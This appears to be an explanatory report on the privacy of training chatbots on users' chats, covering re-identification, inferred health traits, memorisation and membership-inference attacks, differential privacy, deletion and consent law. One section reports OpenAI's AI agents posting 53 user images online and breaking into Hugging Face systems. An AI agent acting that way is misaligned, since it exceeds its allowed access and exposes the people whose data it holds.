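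The facts can come from several conversations. In WildChat, once one conversation identifies the user, the hashed IP address links that person to the others from the same address. Unless the hash includes a secret value, an attacker could also recover the address itself by hashing all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and looking for the match.

Writing style can also help identify a user. People have habits of punctuation, spelling and word choice that change little from one subject to another. Chat logs preserve these habits, even after names are removed, because few people proofread a message to a chatbot. If a user has five unrelated habits that each occur in one writer in ten, only one writer in 100,000 shares them all. That would leave about two of the roughly 205,000 addresses in WildChat. An attacker still needs something to compare the messages with, such as a blog or forum posts under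 the person's name.

### Traits the user never stated

A persona can make an inference explicit. Suppose the chili user asks for a version low in potassium, then for snacks to take to a four-hour appointment, and later mentions that Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays are never free. A language model might write the persona "on dialysis, needs low-potassium recipes", though the user has never mentioned an illness.

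Someone who read all three messages might have guessed the same, but that takes effort. In a persona, the guess is a single line that an employee or a thief could find by searching millions of users for "dialysis". Deleting the user's name from the persona leaves the diagnosis in place. The chatbot's behaviour can also reveal it, for example if a colleague borrows the user's laptop, asks for lunch ideas and gets a list of meals for kidney patients.

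The diagnosis may also be wrong, since the user could be cooking for their father. Models often made unsupported claims about users in the tests by Sun and colleagues, so a company that stores personas will probably hold some false medical information. A false diagnosis can harm the user as much as a true one if an insurer or employer believes it.

### The September 2026 image leak

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents had sent out data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The links were not publicly listed, and the users had not opted out of training.

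OpenAI removes account details from such data before training, then runs a version of its Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI has said publicly that it can't link the leaked images to accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). Removing these details makes it harder for anyone to trace an image to a user, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from warning the people affected.

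OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images, or whether the images identified real people or were AI-generated. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) also cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that personal details can survive the anonymisation. A face in a photograph is an obvious example, because OpenAI's public Privacy Filter works only on text.

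The leak happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Hosting companies have since removed most of the images. The agents leaked images they had access to, not something a model had learned, so a more private training method would not have helped. OpenAI could have prevented the leak by cutting the agents off from the internet or not giving them the images.

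### What a trained model remembers

A model can also reproduce training data from memory. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* by giving a model the first part of a training example. They counted the example as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly and a control model that had never trained on it did not. The control is necessary because some endings are easy to guess. Most models would complete "boil the beans for ten" with "minutes", whether or not they had seen the recipe.

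Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind planted invented file paths containing people's names in a reward model's training data, labelled them as good completions, and then used the reward model to train a small version of Gemini. The finished model was unlikely to reproduce the reward model's training data, because reinforcement learning used only the reward model's scores and never trained the finished model on the planted text. But most examples the model had memorised during earlier fine-tuning stayed memorised. Training directly on the preference data with IPO, a method similar to DPO, made the model more likely to reproduce that data.

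Even if a model never repeats a text, an attacker may be able to tell that the model was trained on it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, calls this membership inference and describes it as closely connected to training data extraction. For instance, if a clinic trained a chatbot on its patients' conversations, an attacker who already had someone's message and confirmed that it was in the training data would learn that the person was a patient.

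Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack for preference pairs. It compares the trained chatbot, π, with the model it started from, π_ref:

Δ = π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) − π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)

Suppose training made the short chili recipe three times as probable as before and the long recipe half as probable, so Δ is 2.5. For a similar pair outside the training data, the ratios might be 1.3 and 0.9, giving a Δ of only 0.4. The attacker guesses that pairs with a large Δ were in the training data. DPO is vulnerable because it trains the chatbot to widen the gap between these ratios for the pairs in its training data.

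The table gives the attack's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The PPO chatbots learned from a reward model using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Chatbot | Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange answers, ranked by votes | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Stack Exchange answers, ranked by votes | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews, positive preferred | 0.77 | 0.55 |
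| Mistral-7B | Film reviews, positive preferred | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The privacy difference between DPO and PPO nearly disappears when Mistral is trained to write positive film reviews. Feng and colleagues explain that this task is easy enough for a capable model to learn a general rule without memorising much. Chat logs are probably closer to the Stack Exchange data, since users' complaints don't follow one simple rule. On the Stack Exchange task, PPO protected privacy better than DPO, and a reward model also scored the PPO chatbot's answers somewhat higher.

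An AUROC of 0.93 is less alarming when few of the texts an attacker tries were in the training data. Such an attack might flag 79% of the texts that were in the data and 10% of those that weren't. If one candidate text in 100 was in the data, only about 7% of the flagged texts would have been in it. The attacker also needs the exact text, the starting model and both models' probabilities. Someone who can only chat with a commercial chatbot has neither the starting model nor the probabilities.

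These experiments attacked the finished chatbots. The reward model trains directly on the log and memorises some of it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained reward models on 25 different subsets of each of two datasets and measured how much more often they ranked a pair correctly when it was in their training data. Large differences were rare but tended to involve particular kinds of user. In one dataset, the reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education unless they had trained on those people's choices. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the models may have picked up something about that round rather than about education.

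Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation and didn't attempt an attack, but their results suggest that training with a reward model protects users best when the developer keeps the reward model private. *WildFeedback*, DRIFT and user-guided rewrites all use DPO, so they lack this protection. Their training adjusts the probabilities of the chatbot's answers, not of the user's messages, but answers often repeat what the user wrote, such as the tenant's address in a letter to a landlord.

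### Filtering, deleting early and reporting totals

Filtering personal details out of the log is the most common defence. OpenAI publicly released its Privacy Filter in April 2026, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI, the filter can run on the user's own machine, so the unfiltered text can stay there. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that it covers only eight categories of data, doesn't guarantee anonymity in the legal sense and has trouble with languages other than English. Nearly half of WildChat is not in English. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, which means another person reads the text.

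Mireshghallah and colleagues propose that chatbots detect personal details on the user's device and warn users before they send a message. A user who pastes in a contract might then remove the names.

Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much a thief or a careless employee can find on any given day. It also limits research, because a developer who deletes logs after 30 days can't learn how users' preferences change over a year. Any personas, labels or models made from the logs before the deadline remain unless the developer deletes those too.

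Anthropic's Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, has a model describe each group, and discards groups with too few users. An analyst might learn that many people ask for low-potassium recipes but not who they are. These group descriptions are enough to count complaints about length, but not to train a reward model, which needs individual conversations and responses. Clio also limits only what analysts see, since Anthropic still has to store the conversations.

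Federated learning trains a model on users' devices, so their chat logs stay there. Each phone or laptop calculates how the model should change to fit its conversations and sends only that change to a server, which averages the changes from many devices. This would suit a small reward model better than a chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters, which no phone could train. But a change calculated from one person's messages can reveal what they wrote, so developers need to combine federated learning with encryption or added noise.

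### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less difference one record can make. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit, and the examples here ignore it. Suppose D contains the chili conversation and D′ doesn't. With ε at 1, anything that has a 1% chance of happening when the developer trains on D′ has at most a 2.7% chance when the developer trains on D. An attacker who starts with even odds that the conversation was in the data can become at most 73% sure. With ε at 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, and the same attacker could become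 99.97% sure. The guarantee is then very weak, though actual attacks may be much less accurate than it allows.

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each record can move the model's parameters in one training step, then adding random noise to hide any one record's contribution. The guarantee doesn't cover what a model learns about people in general. If a model learns that requests for low-potassium food often come from people on dialysis, it can infer that a user who makes such a request may be on dialysis, even if that user's conversations were never in the training data.

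Protecting everything a user did takes more noise than protecting one message. Suppose a company wants to publish the number of hearts on a million responses, which would be about 1,000 at Meta's rate. One response can change the count by at most one, so with ε at 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hearts, which hardly matters. But if one user can receive 100 responses, the noise has to hide a change of up to 100 hearts, and the standard deviation rises to 141. Meta's moderate version gained only about 97 hearts per million responses, so the noise could easily hide a gain of that size. Counting at most five hearts per user would cut the standard deviation to about 7, but it would leave out some hearts from users who gave more than five.

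The loss of accuracy in preference training depends on what has to stay private. In the simplest case, only the user's choice between two answers is private. The user's device reports the true choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise, so nobody who sees the report can be sure which answer the user chose. The table shows the effect if 73% of users prefer the short chili recipe.

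| ε | Choices reversed | Reported share preferring the short recipe | Comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 72% | 1.1 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 5.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 38% | 56% | 21 times as many |

With ε at 1, a reward model trained on the reports without correction would learn a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.43 between the recipes instead of 1.0. A developer who knows how often devices reverse choices can correct the gap, but has to collect the extra comparisons to do so. A company with millions of users might accept this for a common request, but not for a rare one. The guarantee in the table also covers only a single choice. If a user makes 20 choices, each with an ε of 1, the combined limit is an ε of 20, which gives practically no protection.

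Reversing choices doesn't hide the conversation. To hide it, the developer has to add noise during training, which usually reduces accuracy more than reversing choices does because the noise affects every parameter. Feng and colleagues suggest this as a defence against their attack but didn't test it.

### Deleting a conversation after training

When a user deletes a conversation, the company can erase it from the log, but a model that has already trained on it stays the same. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. If the deleted conversation affected step 1,000, it also affected every later step, so the company can't remove its influence by reversing step 1,000 alone.

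The sure way to remove the conversation's influence is to retrain the model without it. A developer can reduce the computation needed by dividing users into ten groups, training a separate reward model on each and averaging their scores. A deletion then requires retraining only one reward model, but each model learns from only a tenth of the data. Any chatbot trained on the old scores would also need retraining. Further training on other data isn't a reliable substitute, since some of the code examples stayed memorised through reinforcement learning.

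The developer also has to find everything made from the conversation. In *WildFeedback*, for example, a single complaint produces a summary of the user's preferences and a new answer from GPT-4, and deleting the original removes neither. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a public dataset. ShareLM's browser extension gives donors 24 hours to delete a chat before uploading it, which is probably their last chance to be sure that nobody else has it.

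Anonymisation can make deletion even harder. If a company removes account details from its training data, as OpenAI does, it may be unable to tell which stored conversations belong to a user who wants them deleted.

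## Have users consented, and what does the law require?

Deleting a conversation does little once a model has trained on it, so users who object have to opt out beforehand. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, so the companies treat users as willing unless they opt out. Opting out usually takes one switch, but at several companies, users who have done so can still submit a conversation for training by rating an answer.

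### What each company does with consumer chats

| Chatbot | Trains on personal accounts by default? | What refusing covers | Effect of a thumbs rating after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | New chats | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | The user chooses, but the 2025 pop-up had the switch on | New or resumed chats | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation |
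| Gemini | Yes | Future chats | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats |
| Copilot (app from August 2026) | No | There is no training switch | Microsoft doesn't train foundation models on it |
| Grok | Yes, at least on X | New chats | xAI may train on the feedback, and on X also on the conversation |
| Meta AI | Yes | No opt-out in the US; EU and UK users can object to future use | The question doesn't arise in the US |

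In ChatGPT, the setting that allows training on a user's chats is labelled "Improve the model for everyone" and is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can also opt out through a privacy portal. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only to leave new conversations out of training, so someone who mentions a kidney disease in March and opts out in April has no assurance about the March chats. Even with that setting off, OpenAI may train on new sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a separate setting for training on a user's full working environment.

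*ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, collected complaints from people who said that the setting allowing training on their chats had turned back on by itself. Others said that theirs had stayed off for years. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, and nobody has established what happened.

Refusing training has more drawbacks in Gemini than in ChatGPT, where users can refuse and keep their chat history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a single setting, Keep Activity, controls both training and chat history, so a user who turns it off stops saving new chats and loses some connected apps. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even after the user deletes it.

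Microsoft has moved away from training on chats. In the older Copilot app, it trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, was under 18, or lived in one of several excluded countries, such as Brazil and South Korea. In the app released in August 2026, it does not train foundation models on prompts, responses or feedback, and the listed privacy controls do not include a switch for training. Microsoft may still use feedback to improve Copilot. The wording leaves unclear whether this could include training a small classifier to predict thumbs-ups, as Meta has done.

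Microsoft's promise about past data also changed. Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024) quotes the company as saying that opting out would exclude past, present and future data. For the older app, Microsoft's promise now covers only future conversations.

Grok users may need to opt out of training twice, because the social network X has its own setting. X introduced that setting with the box already ticked, according to TechRadar's *X is now using your posts (and more) to train its Grok*. xAI (2025) also lets users opt out on Grok's own site and app, but people who don't log in can't do so in some regions outside the EU and UK.

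Meta says that it trains on people's interactions with its AI features and mentions no way to opt out. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that US users cannot opt out.

Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or its API unless the organisation opts in, and Anthropic and xAI have similar rules. Companies have secrets to protect and lawyers who read contracts. But consumers also paste their employers' documents into chatbots, and the business default doesn't cover those conversations.

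### Ratings that override the switch

If a ChatGPT user has switched training off but gives an answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. For the chili user, that could be twenty messages, including those where they adjust the recipe to a potassium limit and mention their four-hour appointments. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude. Anthropic stores the rated conversation for up to five years, without the user's ID, and may train on it. Its business customers aren't fully exempt, since Anthropic may also train on chats that they report through the feedback buttons. X advises people who don't want their Grok conversations used for training not to rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

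Google collects the most context with feedback. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects their chats from the last 24 hours, which could include chats unrelated to the feedback.

Few people are likely to see a thumbs-up on one response as permission to use the whole conversation, even though rating is a deliberate act and the companies disclose this consequence. Ratings also give developers a skewed sample of the people who refused training, because the log contains their ratings but none of the complaints or copying in their other chats.

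### Anthropic's 2025 change of terms

*Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that Anthropic had not previously trained on consumer chats. In August 2025 it began asking users whether it could. Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

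Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if they refuse. Resuming an old chat presumably brings in its earlier messages too, because Anthropic may use the entire related conversation. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, Anthropic may use it to train models for its Safeguards team even if the user refused training.

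Everybody had to respond, which most companies don't require, but the design of the pop-up weakened the choice. According to a news report carried by Techyes, it had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to on. A user who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to both the new terms and training.

### What the policies disclose, and what defaults do

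Jennifer King's group at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. The group could not be more certain because it relied on what the companies had published, and the policies often left out essential information. Microsoft has since changed its policy. ABC News reports that King advises users to use temporary chats, opt out where possible and keep checking the policies for updates.

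In an older experiment on how much defaults matter, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002, *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*) asked people who had filled in an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and about 96% agreed when they had to tick a box to say no, so the default decided the answer for roughly half of them.

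Most people care more about their private conversations than about survey invitations, so the effect on chatbot settings may be smaller. But when a user leaves the training setting unchanged, the reason is as unclear as when they leave a response unrated. They may be happy to help, may not care, or may never have seen the setting.

### The EU's legitimate-interest test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interests, which doesn't require the user's agreement. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with text chats in the EU and UK, but on consent for Memory and for training on voice recordings. Meta also relies on legitimate interests, as its *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* and the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta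 starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explain. Microsoft held off training on consumer data from the European Economic Area, according to its *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to apply the three-step legitimate interest test to AI models. A company that fails any step can't use legitimate interest as its legal basis.

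The company first names its interest, which must be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB says that developing a chatbot to assist users could qualify. "Learning how long people want recipes to be" should therefore qualify easily, while "improving AI" may be too vague.

Next, the company has to show that it needs the data for that purpose and that no less intrusive method would work. It could find out whether most people want shorter recipes by counting complaints. Training a general reward model requires individual conversations, but they don't have to be linked to user accounts. If chats from users who agreed would train an equally good model, the company has little reason to use everyone else's. The company could point to WildReward, which improved when Peng and colleagues drew the same amount of data from more people. That result supports including many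 users but doesn't show that a company needs all of them.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the user's rights. Regulators consider how private the data are, what could happen to the person, and whether the person could reasonably expect this use. A chatbot user probably expects the company to store a conversation so that they can return to it, but may not expect their complaint about a chili recipe to be used to train the next version of the chatbot. According to the EDPB, mentioning this use in a privacy policy isn't necessarily enough to create that expectation. A company can improve its position by removing names, waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object, and accepting objections without asking for reasons.

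The EDPB left national regulators to decide each case. Training a reward model on filtered chats without consent seems reasonably defensible if users first get a clear notice and an easy way to opt out. Storing a persona without consent seems much harder to defend, because the persona must be linked to the user's account and may contain guesses about their health.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or even the model. The company might argue that the finished model contains no personal data, but the EDPB accepts this only if the chance of extracting such data is insignificant. That would be difficult to show for a chatbot trained with DPO on raw logs, given how well the attack by Feng and colleagues worked.

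#### Objections, sensitive data, children and other people

Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object, for reasons related to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An opt-out switch requires no reason. Neither an objection nor an opt-out removes what a model has already learned. When Meta accepts an objection, for example, it promises to leave the person's data out of future development.

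Article 9 prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data in bulk without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Any large chat log contains at least one such item. The court had also held in 2022 that data can be sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so the persona "on dialysis" would probably count even though the user never mentioned an illness. The EDPB's opinion is the main guidance for preference modelling, but it contains no analysis of Article 9, the field's biggest legal problem.

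The balancing test gives extra weight to the interests of children. OpenAI lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, while Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training in the older Copilot app. Exclusion is safer for children, but it works only if the company knows which users are under 18.

People who are only mentioned in a chat have the fewest practical options. A professor who pastes in a draft recommendation letter can switch training off, but the student can't, and probably doesn't know that the letter is there. The student also has rights under the GDPR, but to use them they would have to guess which company has the letter, and the company would have to find it, possibly after it has removed the names. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's revised policy explicitly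 covers collecting what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

#### Reform and enforcement

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. They would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. They would also allow some sensitive data to remain if a company had tried to keep it out and removed what it found. The changes would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them. Companies that train on chats would then gain most from the change on sensitive data, since many already rely on legitimate interests.

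Enforcement has been less decisive than one might expect from the rules. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and partly for failings in transparency and age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on posts that users had made public themselves. That ruling is therefore a poor guide to how courts would treat private chats.

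### US law and the Federal Trade Commission

The US has no general federal privacy law, and companies there don't need a legal basis to train on chats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so its power depends largely on what a company has told its users. If a company promised not to train on chats and then trained on them, the FTC could treat that as deception. In 2024 the agency warned AI companies against quietly and retroactively changing their terms to loosen their data policies. Anthropic's change carries less of this risk because the company notified users and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats.

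The FTC can also order companies to delete trained models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It could likewise order the deletion of a reward model built on wrongly obtained chats.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC has been investigating possible consumer protection violations by the two companies and reportedly asked for documents about their privacy policies. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the inquiry could establish whether the companies' practices match their promises. It can't by itself give users a right to refuse training.

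California residents can ask a company to show them their data, delete it and stop selling it. State rules also require companies to use data proportionately and in ways people would expect. But the state's privacy law gives users no general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats. Federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the child's age.

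### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

A court can order a company to keep conversations regardless of the user's settings. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This included temporary chats and conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within about 30 days. The order didn't cover enterprise accounts or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, so consumers again had less protection.

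OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The dispute then turned to which conversations it had to disclose. News organisations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only conversations relevant to the case. In November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

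Neither order let OpenAI train on the preserved chats. But people whose conversations were in the sample had no say in whether the other side's lawyers and experts could examine those chats under confidentiality rules. A court can stop a company from deleting logs after 30 days as promised, but only if the company stored them in the first place.

### Consent in the public datasets

WildChat asked users for consent more directly than most companies do. Before chatting, visitors had to accept an agreement about collecting, using and sharing their data, then confirm a second message. Everyone who reached the chatbot had therefore agreed to publication, at least formally. Most people could easily refuse, since they could use ChatGPT elsewhere, but refusing was harder for people in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't offer it.

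Some of those users entered details such as passport numbers, which makes it doubtful that they had read the agreement and remembered that their conversations could be published. They also consented before the conversation, when they couldn't know what they would disclose.

ShareLM's donors have to install an extension and can delete a chat before uploading it, which is much better evidence of willingness. The effort probably also explains why there were so few donors. ShareChat's share links are the weakest evidence of consent among the three collections, because someone who shares a funny answer with friends hasn't agreed to research or training. In all three, people who appear only in other people's messages have not consented.

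### Opt-out or opt-in?

The best argument for opt-out is that people who volunteer their data are unusual, while a reward model shapes a chatbot's answers for everyone. *Recruiting patients to medical research* (Junghans, Feder and colleagues, 2005) tested the two approaches by randomly assigning 510 patients with angina, a heart condition, to an opt-in or opt-out invitation to a study. Of those who had to opt in, 38% took part, compared with 50% of those whom the researchers contacted unless they opted out. Opt-in also missed many of the sicker patients, whom the researchers most needed to hear from. Only 9% of the opt-in participants had trouble with everyday activities, compared with 20% of the opt-out participants.

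Something similar could happen with chat logs. In this invented example, 20% of users discuss their health with the chatbot, and they are more reluctant to share.

| | Health users who share | Other users who share | Health users' share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Opt-out | 70% | 90% | 16% |

Both samples under-represent the health users, but the opt-in sample under-represents them much more and is less than a third the size of the other. A chatbot trained on it might learn little about how someone on dialysis wants a recipe explained. Weighting could correct some of the under-representation, but only if the developer knows which users are missing.

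Defenders of opt-in can answer that the extra people in the opt-out sample include many who never made a choice. The survey experiment suggests that the default would determine whether perhaps half of all users are included. Better data for the company and better answers for everyone else are real benefits, but many medical studies also have real benefits, and researchers still ask for consent. The health users in the table also have the most to lose if a chat leaks, and an opt-out default includes more of them. Companies seem to accept the principle of asking first when customers can bargain, since they ask businesses to opt in.

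Opt-in seems better for personas and for raw chats on sensitive subjects, where a mistake could badly hurt one person and the law already tends to favor consent. Opt-out is easier to justify for a private reward model trained on filtered complaints, provided that users get clear notice, an opt-out setting that a thumbs-up can't override, and time to use it before training starts.

A company could also require users to choose without preselecting an answer. Anthropic came close in 2025, when it required a choice but preset the switch. Some users would still click whatever was quickest, but the company would have an answer from everyone. It could then offer to pay a random sample of the users who refused for a few of their conversations, and measure how much their preferences differ from those of users who agreed.
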